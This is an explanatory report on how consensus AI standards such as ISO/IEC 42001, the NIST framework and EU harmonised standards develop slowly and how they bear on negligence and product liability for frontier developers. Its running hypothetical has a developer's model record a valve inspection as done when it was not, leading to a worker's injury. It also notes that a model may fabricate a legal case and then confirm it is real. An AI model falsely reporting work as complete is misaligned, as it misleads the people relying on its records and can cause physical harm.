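# How slow consensus standards shape liability and safety incentives for frontier AI

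## What is a consensus standard, and how can it affect liability?

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as cutting a screw thread, storing a file or running a safety check. A consensus standard is one that a committee of interested parties writes under rules that require general agreement. Engineers have used such standards for more than a century, and committees are now writing them for artificial intelligence. Most are voluntary, but they can still matter a great deal in court, because a judge or jury deciding whether a company was careful enough will want to know what experts in the field had agreed was good practice.

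Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have an interest in how much weight that agreement carries. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, suspect that many AI firms call for standards partly to protect themselves against future injury claims. Whether a standard can protect them depends on what kind of document it is and what effect the law gives it.

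### Who writes standards

The best-known body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a joint committee on information technology, and its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. The IEEE, an association of engineers, writes its own standards, including one from 2021 on dealing with ethical concerns during system design. Companies can also bring finished work to a standards body. Adobe released its PDF file format in 1993 and offered it in 2007 to ISO, which had approved it as an international standard by 2008.

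In Europe, two organisations that usually act together, CEN and CENELEC, do this work. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Part of its job is to draft harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. These standards gain a special legal status once the Commission publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission has asked for AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The requested standards concern what EU law calls high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, and not general-purpose models as such.

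Standards bodies follow different procedures, but the AI Standards Hub, in *Standards at a glance*, finds the same six broad stages in all of them. At ISO, the national bodies in the relevant committee first vote on a proposal for three months. A simple majority of the participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group of experts, who sit as individuals rather than national delegates, then writes drafts until its members agree. The parent committee takes comments and votes on the result, and may go through several more drafts. All ISO members then have three months to comment and vote on a draft international standard, followed by two months for a yes-or-no vote on the final text. The last stage is publication.

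The three ballots with fixed lengths add up to eight months, and the drafting between them has no set limit. In each of the last two votes, two-thirds of the committee's participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. If 40 countries vote, 11 of them can send the text back even if the other 29 support it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that issues voluntary guidance on AI. Its staff consult the public but settle the text themselves, so the guidance is not strictly a consensus standard, though lawyers use it in much the same way. In November 2026, for example, NIST asked for comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. "SI" stands for super intelligence.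 As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*, a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of AI but did not change the definition of AI in federal statute.

### What a certificate certifies

Two documents on managing risk come up repeatedly in discussions of AI liability. The formal standard is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), which SC 42 prepared and ISO/IEC published that December. It is a management-system standard, which means it sets out how an organisation should manage risk but not how safe the product must be. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses and treats risks, considers the impact of its systems, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The company repeats these steps in a cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act.

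The text leaves the content of these steps largely to the company. Its introduction says that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and that organisations can combine other frameworks with their own experience. ISO's page for the standard says it offers a way to manage risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A company can hire an outside auditor to check that it conforms. DQS sells this service and describes it in *ISO 42001 explained* as a two-stage audit, a certificate if the company passes, and periodic checks afterwards.

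NIST's counterpart, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is looser. It groups the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and is meant for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after several public drafts and workshops, added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, and is now revising the main text. Some of the revision has little to do with safety engineering. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

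A performance standard, by contrast, sets a result that the product must reach in a defined test. Under US rules for bicycle helmets, for example, a laboratory drops the helmet under fixed conditions, and the shock to a dummy head inside must stay below a limit. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework sets a comparable requirement for an AI model, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers or a minimum score before release. Even under the NIST framework's "measure" function, the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could both conform in full even if one's model fails once in a million tasks and the other's fails once in a hundred, provided each followed a proper process for assessing and accepting its risk.

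Tests of models exist, but Hurwitz and Lu note that much of this work appears in documents developers write about their own products, such as system cards and reports of attempts to break a model's safeguards, rather than in mature consensus standards. NIST has taken a step towards outside measurement. Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) that the agency's platform uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A grade becomes a performance standard only when someone sets the minimum a model must reach.

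### Negligence, product liability and regulators

Kestrin, a hypothetical frontier developer, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A chemical plant uses Kestrin's model to run its maintenance schedule. The model logs a valve inspection as complete when nobody has done it. The valve fails, and steam burns a technician. Researchers had already published a test for this model error, and two of Kestrin's competitors ran it before every release. Kestrin did not run the test, which its certificate did not require.

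The technician could sue Kestrin for negligence. She would have to prove that Kestrin owed her a duty to take care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the accident, and that she suffered harm. Her burns make harm easy to prove. Causation is harder, because Kestrin will argue that the plant could have checked the valve itself. The certificate matters mainly to breach, which the court decides by comparing what Kestrin did with the standard of care, the level of caution that the law demands. That standard is objective. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man ignored his neighbours' warnings that his haystack might catch fire, and it did. The court held him to what a prudent person would have done, whatever he had believed. Kestrin's sincere confidence in its model will therefore not help it much.

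Her other option is a product liability claim, which depends more on the product than on its maker's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a cracked casting, and seldom arises in software whose copies are identical. A design defect is a flaw in the design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Depending on the state, the technician would show that the model was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, that its risks outweighed its usefulness, or that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger, in this case that the model sometimes records unfinished work as finished.

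Kestrin might reply that product liability does not apply to it because it sells an online service, which is an open legal question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death after he used a chatbot, a federal court let key claims go forward in May 2025. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could rule. European countries have their own fault-based liability laws, and an EU directive governs liability for defective products.

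Enforcement by a regulator is separate from a private lawsuit. A regulator acts for the public, can often act before anyone is hurt, and usually imposes a fine or an order rather than winning compensation for a victim. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, gives examples from the Federal Trade Commission, which has pursued sellers of phone apps for claiming their apps could detect skin cancer and, in other cases, has made companies destroy algorithms built on unlawfully obtained data. Satisfying a regulator does not by itself defeat a private claim, so the technician could still sue Kestrin even if it had satisfied every agency with an interest in its model.

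### Four things a standard can do in law

The most common effect, and the weakest, is that the standard becomes evidence, which the court weighs along with everything else. Kestrin shows the jury its certificate, risk register and audit reports. The technician's expert answers that none of these documents covers false maintenance logs, and points to the test that competitors were using. American courts have long refused to let an industry decide for itself what the law requires, most famously in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, takes a similar approach to binding product safety regulations. Complying with one counts in the maker's favour but does not rule out a defect, while breaking one makes the product defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses.

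Hurwitz and Lu used keyword searches to collect 107 reported cases that discussed industry standards. They found that compliance was almost never conclusive and that non-compliance alone was rarely enough to establish liability. A sample collected this way cannot yield reliable percentages. Hurwitz and Lu also drafted the survey with ChatGPT, and one of their footnotes appears to merge two different cases. The general pattern, which matches the *Restatement*, is safer to rely on than any single citation.

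A legislature can go further and create a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion the court must start from but the other side may disprove. Michigan and Texas have such laws for some products. If one covered Kestrin's certificate, the court would begin by assuming that the model was not defective. The effect would depend on what the technician needed to rebut that assumption. She has to prove her case anyway, so the presumption would change little if any good evidence could rebut it. It would matter much more if she could rebut it only by proving that the standard itself was inadequate, because she would then have to challenge the committee's work as well as Kestrin's.

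The EU's presumption of conformity is similar, but it applies against public authorities. A product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers, and the Commission explains that the authorities must then prove otherwise. The presumption does not decide a claim for compensation, and Kestrin's certificate would not trigger it in any case. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry, lists a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 that appeared in Slovenia in May 2026, but a European edition is not automatically a harmonised standard. The Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and has asked for a new standard instead.

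A full safe harbour goes further and removes liability from anyone who meets its conditions. American legislatures have granted protection close to this in a few narrow fields. Under such a rule, the technician could prove that a better test existed, that it was cheap and that Kestrin knew about it, and still lose. Her lawyers would have to argue about the conditions, such as whether the certificate was in force on the day, whether it covered the team that built this model, and whether Kestrin had told the auditor the truth.

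The last effect is displacement, which US lawyers call pre-emption. Federal law can override state law, including the state rules under which injured people sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not use state law to claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag. A federal rule had deliberately let carmakers choose among several ways of restraining passengers, and the claim would have removed that choice. If Congress passed a comparable law on testing AI models, a court might dismiss the technician's claim without considering the certificate. Courts hesitate to read a statute this way unless Congress has been clear, and detailed regulation alone is not enough. A voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 cannot override state law unless a federal law gives it a role.

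Most of the difficulty in Kestrin's case arises because a better test existed and the standard did not require it. This is a realistic situation, since SC 42's text dates from December 2023 and a developer releasing a model three years later can hold a valid certificate under it. A lagging standard is one that requires less than the best safety practice already known and feasible at the time. If the certificate protects Kestrin from liability, the company can skip the test and leave the risk with people like the technician. If the certificate carries no weight in court, Kestrin has less reason to seek one, and courts lose a useful record of what the company did. How, then, does a lagging standard affect injured people and a developer's spending on safety?

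## Why do AI standards arrive so late?

The harm a lagging standard can do depends partly on how far behind it falls, and in the European Union the delay can be measured. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One of them gained legal effect 41 months later, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. Voting rules account for some of that time, but probably less than their reputation for slowness suggests.

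### What slows the drafting

Standards bodies use "consensus" to mean more than a majority. The American National Standards Institute defines it as substantial agreement among the affected interests, and requires the committee to consider every objection and try to resolve it. A member who would lose a vote can therefore still delay a standard for months by raising objections.

In the European procedure, which resembles ISO's, a finished draft then goes to a public enquiry, open to anyone through the national standards bodies, and after that to a formal vote. Fixed ballots like ISO's would take up only eight of the 41 months, so most of the time must go on drafting and reaching agreement before anybody votes.

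The standards bodies do not pay the experts who draft standards. Employers or sponsors cover the experts' time, and most have other jobs. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the European delay partly to the standards organisations' limited resources and the number and complexity of the documents. He also describes JTC 21, the joint committee on AI, as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Its size and diversity are good for representation, but they also mean there are more people to persuade. Long projects are hardest on groups without commercial backing. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission acknowledged that the length and cost of the process are among the main difficulties for consumer, environmental, labour and small-business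 organisations, although EU grants offset most of their costs.

AI poses an extra problem because nobody has settled how to measure much of what the law requires. A committee writing a helmet test can build on tests that laboratories already run, but Smith notes that for parts of the AI Act, the regulator asked for standards where there was no state of the art to write down. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards makes this problem harder to avoid because it calls for reproducible tests that can verify compliance objectively. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

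Novelty can't fully explain the delay. Smith points out that the revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, even though cement is much better understood than AI. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment.

### How much commercial interest adds

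The best measurement of how money affects a standards committee comes from *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012), a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF writes many of the standards that make the internet work, and it slowed down between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. Simcoe examined whether commercialization had caused the slowdown.

A committee can slow down for reasons other than commercial conflict, such as harder problems or overworked editors, so Simcoe needed a comparison. Besides its endorsed standards, the IETF publishes documents that record a new idea without endorsing it. Both go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that endorses nothing. Simcoe used these unendorsed documents to estimate how long a standard would have taken without commercial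 conflict. He then checked whether the extra time that standards needed grew with the committee's share of private-sector participants, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

In the 2010 manuscript of the article, Simcoe estimates that each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an extra 234 days, or about eight months, for a typical standard. The effect was larger in the parts of the internet where the underlying technology was changing faster. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe takes this as a sign that these authors were less able, or less willing, to make concessions.

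His model shows why concessions matter. Each committee member backs a proposal, the proposals improve over time, and in each round the member with the best one asks the others to accept it. That member can offer a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence in return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member of a three-person committee expects to gain 10 by waiting for another round. The proposal on the table is worth 15 to its sponsor and 8 to each of the other two, so the sponsor has to give each of them another 2. If the sponsor loses exactly as much as the others gain from its concessions, it gives up 4 in all, keeps 11, and the committee agrees.

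Now suppose that a concession loses half its value in the transfer. To deliver 2 to each of the others, the sponsor must give up 8 and would keep only 7, so it does better to wait. Yet the three members would have received 31 in total by agreeing, and they receive 30 by waiting. In Simcoe's model, a committee takes too long only when members both have a private stake in which proposal wins and can compensate the losers only through wasteful concessions. If either condition is missing, the committee waits only as long as the prospect of a better proposal justifies.

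The estimate of 7.8 days does not apply to AI. Simcoe studied compatibility standards, where a company can profit when the committee chooses its technology, but a standard on AI risk management does not involve choosing a winning product. The estimate also assumes that, without company involvement, delays would have changed by the same amount for endorsed standards and unendorsed documents. If the standards were also becoming technically harder, the estimate is too high.

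The mechanism probably applies to AI standards too. In the model, a company's private stake can be the cost of redesigning its product to fit someone else's standard, and an AI developer faces a similar cost if its testing differs from a committee's draft. A committee writing a safety standard also has few concessions to offer. It cannot share out patent royalties, so the easiest way to win over a reluctant company is to make the requirement weaker or vaguer. If so, seeking consensus would tend to make standards undemanding as well as late.

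### The European timetable

The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, so the committee began work while legislators were still settling the requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the standards were due in April 2025, and the Commission issued an updated request in June with a deadline of August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

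In October 2025 the technical boards of the two organisations agreed on what they called an exceptional package of measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Each draft would still go to public enquiry, but if the result was positive the organisations would skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. The organisations aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

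One objection to the October measures is that they weaken the consensus that gives a standard its authority. Working groups normally develop the text themselves, and the formal vote gives national members a last chance to refuse it. Under the measures, a few people finish the text, and a sound criticism made at the enquiry may not change the first edition, so a standard could acquire legal effect with faults that someone had already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC answered that the measure was temporary, that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders, and that it had a duty to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness and consensus.

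In Simcoe's model, the merits of the October measures depend on how committees use the time. Cutting time spent on bargaining loses little, but the measures may also cut time spent finding a better proposal. They also favour people who were already deeply involved, which could leave out a researcher who reports a better test late in the process.

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was "aware and concerned" about the delay. It had no plan at that stage to write common specifications, the AI Act's substitute for standards, but it was considering guidance to fill the gap. The EU legislature then postponed the duties themselves. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on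 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

Developers of AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in the EU AI Act now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the deadline moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The missing standards were among the stated reasons for both extensions. Besides leaving developers with an outdated document, the delay in standards therefore helped postpone the legal duties that the standards were meant to explain. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than necessary, while competitors that had done nothing avoided the penalties they might have expected.

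During the same weeks, CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, which its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption to 12 July 2026. The standard sets out how organisations that provide AI systems in any sector should define, run and maintain a quality management system. The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

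EN 18286 is a management-system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001. Under the Commission's checklist, however, requirements in a harmonised standard should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. A management-system standard was still needed because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Providers now have an officially recognised way to organise their work, but so far no officially recognised standard for the accuracy or robustness of the systems they sell.

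Those other documents were still in development on 21 October 2026, when the Parliament's research service last updated its briefing. CEN and CENELEC had promised them for that quarter. The Commission has meanwhile proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standards in every sector. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software, among the problems behind the proposal. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software and welcomes the proposal. The Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt it.

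### Who sits on the committee

If commercial stakes slow a committee and soften its text, the number of members who work for the companies concerned matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, found that 54 of 143 JTC 21 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM and at least three from Google. Civil society made up 9% of the committee.

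The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different figure, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In that questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two figures may be compatible, because the questionnaire covered the working groups and a self-employed consultant could be classed as independent in one count and as industry in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the committee's online platform lists the national standards body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission said it had no official statistics either.

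It also defended industry's presence, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know the technology and that companies are the main users of the result. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's expert groups, it would have to exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. Groups other than large technology companies hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

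Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents to be public. These demands have some legal basis, because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission replied that the ruling applies only once the Official Journal has published a standard's reference. Until then, it argued, releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards through their national members. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the same public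 interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission attached a separate reply from CEN and CENELEC. Under their internal rules, working documents should not leave the bodies taking part in the work. They pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft at the enquiry stage. They also said they had gone further for AI than for other standards, with a public website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, but none of these shows who argued for what.

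Anjinho's decision is dated 25 November 2026, and her office announced it two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. The outcome was milder than the headline. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

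Secrecy could matter in a lawsuit. Suppose Kestrin, the developer whose model logged a valve inspection that never took place, relied on a European standard that did not require a test for that error. The injured technician would want to know whether the committee had never heard of the test or had rejected it because companies objected to the cost. In the second case, the standard would be much weaker evidence of what careful experts believed. She would struggle to find out, because the minutes are closed and the experts' employers are unlisted.

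### Standards for frontier models

Most of this activity does not directly concern frontier models. The European standards for high-risk systems affect a frontier model mainly when somebody builds it into such a system. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and had instead pointed their developers to a code of practice. A frontier developer can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but on the same terms as any other organisation that works with AI.

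In the United States, NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift is more relevant to frontier AI, but it is not a consensus standard. NIST has also tried to shorten the slowest part of the consensus process. Under a pilot that began in 2025, its staff collect suggestions from the public, write a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and offer it to a standards body, which takes it through the usual stages. The committee therefore starts with a text to discuss, but its members still have to agree. The early topics were the documentation of models and datasets and the testing of AI systems in general, neither of which is specific to frontier models.

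The Frontier Model Forum deals almost entirely with frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and it publishes reports on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Because its members are developers, it can act without the agreement of consumer groups, trade unions or national standards bodies. For the same reason, its reports are not consensus standards in the sense used here. A court would be more likely to treat them as evidence of industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do.

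AI models can change a lot while a committee works. In November 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and their best GPT-4 set-up answered 39% correctly. Two years later Google reported 92% for Gemini 3 Pro on a subset of the same questions. Both dates fall within the 41 months between the Commission's request and the legal effect of EN 18286. Exam scores do not measure safety, but a model that knows much more science needs different safety tests, particularly of whether it can help with weapons. A committee that fixed its list of tests in 2023 would have missed some of them.

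If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in December 2026, and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in May 2030. The committee might finish sooner, since it could start from the code of practice. It might also take longer, because a test for whether a model is safe to release is an unfamiliar kind of document, unlike the quality management system that EN 18286 covers.

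## Does following a standard protect a developer in a US court?

In most US courts, following a standard helps a defendant but does not decide the case. Unless a statute or federal pre-emption changes that, a developer that met a lagging standard can still lose to a plaintiff who proves that better practice existed. How hard that is to prove depends on the kind of claim, the state, and the evidence the plaintiff can find outside the standard.

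### A whole trade can lag

The best-known statement of the rule comes from *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. On 8 March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight. By noon the next day a gale was blowing. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, its pumps failed, and it sank off the New Jersey coast after the crew had got off.

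Weather reports broadcast from Arlington had predicted stronger winds, and other tows that received the reports took shelter. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the reports because the only radios on board belonged to crew members and did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied any, and only one company equipped its tugs with radios, according to the opinion as abridged for economics students in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*.

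Judge Learned Hand wrote that courts must have the last word on what care requires. He accepted that common practice in a trade is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions matter so much, he wrote, that a defendant cannot excuse itself by showing that nobody took them. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the court held the tugs liable for not carrying one.

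The ruling was narrower than its most famous passage. Hand went on to say that there was no custom about radios at all, because some tugs had them and some did not. He therefore had only to side with the more careful operators, not condemn a universal practice. He also based liability on the tugs' unseaworthiness, which concerns the condition of a vessel, rather than on ordinary negligence. Later courts have nevertheless applied the passage to negligence in many fields.

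The narrow version may be more useful against Kestrin, the hypothetical developer in the valve accident. The two competitors that tested their models for false inspection records are in the same position as the one company that had radios in 1928. The injured technician can argue that those two were right and Kestrin was too lax. If no developer had run the test, she would have to persuade the court that the whole industry was careless, which would be much harder.

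The *Restatements*, which do not bind courts, generalise the point. Section 295A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* treats custom as a factor in judging negligence, but not a controlling one where a reasonable person would act differently. Under Section 288C, a defendant who obeyed legislation and regulations can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Under Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product's design or warnings can likewise be defective even if they complied with legislation and regulations.

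Sections 288C and 4 cover laws, not voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. But if obeying a binding safety rule does not settle a case, following a voluntary one can hardly do so. The difference between laws and standards matters more when a defendant falls short. Breaking a safety statute can by itself prove negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm, a doctrine called negligence per se, whereas departing from a voluntary standard is only evidence of negligence. Even with a statute, the breach has to be connected to the negligence alleged. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court refused to let a jury infer negligence merely because the defendant had practised medicine without a licence. A developer without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is in a stronger position than that defendant, since no general law requires one.

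### Could AI developers claim the treatment doctors get?

Medicine is the main exception to *The T. J. Hooper*. In a malpractice case, professional custom largely sets the standard of care, and the patient usually needs another doctor to testify that the defendant fell below it. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school meets the standard even if most colleagues think the treatment wrong. A patient will therefore find it very hard to win by arguing that the whole profession's practice is outdated.

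*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) considers whether the same rule should apply to people who build AI. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, points out that the ordinary test of reasonable care works well only when a community shares norms. Software engineers have tried for decades to define reasonable development practice and still disagree. AI practice is changing quickly and varies between applications, so custom is arguably a better measure than a single idea of what a reasonable developer would do.

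Choi does not think this would let the industry regulate itself. Experts would have to describe the custom in open court, which would make good practice more visible, and courts could still impose liability for obviously unacceptable conduct. He suggests compiling lists of the worst AI practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

Some of Choi's observations count against this view. Commercial AI systems use similar methods, and the community that builds them is fairly small, so developers may agree on more than software engineers in general do. If they do, the main reason for deferring to custom disappears. Choi also doubts that the NIST framework currently provides a usable measure of care, since it sets no thresholds and NIST acknowledges in it a lack of consensus on how to measure risk.

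The lack of licensing is another obstacle. A careless doctor can face a licensing board as well as a lawsuit, whereas computer scientists need no licence. Hurwitz and Lu think this will make courts less willing to presume that AI companies' usual practice is reasonable. In the standards cases they surveyed, they found no strong parallel to the deference courts give doctors' usual practice. Choi is not convinced that a profession needs licensing, though he acknowledges that many commentators are. He adds that AI professionals would probably need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for them when he wrote.

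The medical rule would help defendants considerably when standards lag. If two of five frontier developers ran the maintenance-log test and three did not, a jury applying *The T. J. Hooper* could side with the two. Under the medical rule, the three could present themselves as a respectable school of thought, and Kestrin might win without defending its decision on the merits. A handful of companies could also shape the custom that courts would judge them by, which no individual doctor can do.

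Practice can still change when courts defer to custom. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, and by 1897 American courts were accepting them as evidence, over the objections of many doctors. Surgeons were soon advised to use X-rays in every difficult case, if only to protect themselves. AI safety tests could spread in the same way if courts came to treat the results as valuable evidence, because developers would then want results to show.

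### What 107 cases show

Hurwitz and Lu found their 107 cases by searching Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", for mentions of bodies such as the IEEE, and for arguments about safer designs that also referred to safety standards. They read the results and kept those with a substantive discussion of how a standard bore on the decision. Many of the cases concern ordinary physical products such as ladders, forklifts and helmets.

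The survey's main finding is that compliance is almost never conclusive, but it gives no count, so a reader cannot tell whether "almost never" means two cases or ten. A bigger problem is that the survey relies on reported decisions. A lawyer who learns that a product met every relevant standard may decline to sue, and many lawsuits settle. Neither outcome produces a reported decision, so the survey may understate how much protection compliance gives in practice.

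Hurwitz's use of ChatGPT raises a different concern. He gave it detailed outlines and revised its output, but his checks included asking it whether it had made anything up. This is weak evidence of accuracy because a model that fabricates a case may also confirm that the case is real. Even so, the survey's general conclusion is consistent with the opinion in *The T. J. Hooper* and with *Kim v. Toyota*, discussed below.

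Hurwitz and Lu's typology is probably more useful to a litigant than the main finding. It sorts the disputes by the kind of claim, what a party wants the standard to prove, who wrote it, whether it applies to this defendant, when it appeared, whether an expert has used it reliably, and whether a statute gives it special force. The same standard can be strong on one of these criteria and weak on another.

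Who wrote a standard, and how, can help or hurt a defendant. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia treated ISO's development process as a reason to trust its standards, though it would not tell the jury that violating one automatically proved fault. The consensus process that delays a standard can therefore also make it more persuasive. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court noted evidence that the committee behind a standard might not have represented a broad cross-section of interests. A plaintiff could raise the same doubt about an AI committee on which companies and consultancies hold more than half the seats.

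Parties in AI cases will often argue over whether a standard applies, because one company trains a model, another builds it into a product and a third uses it. Courts have repeatedly refused to judge manufacturers by workplace safety rules written for employers, although some have allowed it where the rule concerned the product itself. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, an Ohio court excluded a hammer standard that the manufacturer offered as evidence that the customer had misused the tool, because jurors might have thought the standard bound the customer. Kestrin could face the same problem if it relied on guidance telling plants to double-check a model's records.

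Experts matter more than this might suggest, because a judge has to decide whether an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the opinion. An expert can base an opinion on a recognised standard, but one who criticises the standard needs another basis. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a California appeals court upheld a judgment entered for the defendant without a trial, in a case where the plaintiff's expert had offered only a personal opinion that standards should be higher. The technician's expert would need to produce the published test, show that it detects false maintenance logs, and explain what Kestrin's competitors did with the results.

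Fryc, writing as a legal intern at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, makes a stronger claim in *Incentives or Obligations?*: following widely adopted standards such as those of NIST and ISO "can prove dispositive" in most strict liability cases about AI, where a maker is liable for a defective product regardless of how careful it was. The post also says that courts are already using frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, but it cites no ruling that has applied the NIST framework.

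The authorities that Fryc does cite support a weaker claim. One describes industry standards as often highly probative, and another accepts advisory guidelines as evidence but notes that they are not conclusive. On strict liability, Fryc relies on a paper's observation that many states let juries hear about industry standards, but admissible evidence does not necessarily decide a case. Another case Fryc cites, *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), allowed evidence of standards that the school district had never adopted, which suggests that a plaintiff could use ISO/IEC 42001 against a developer that had ignored it.

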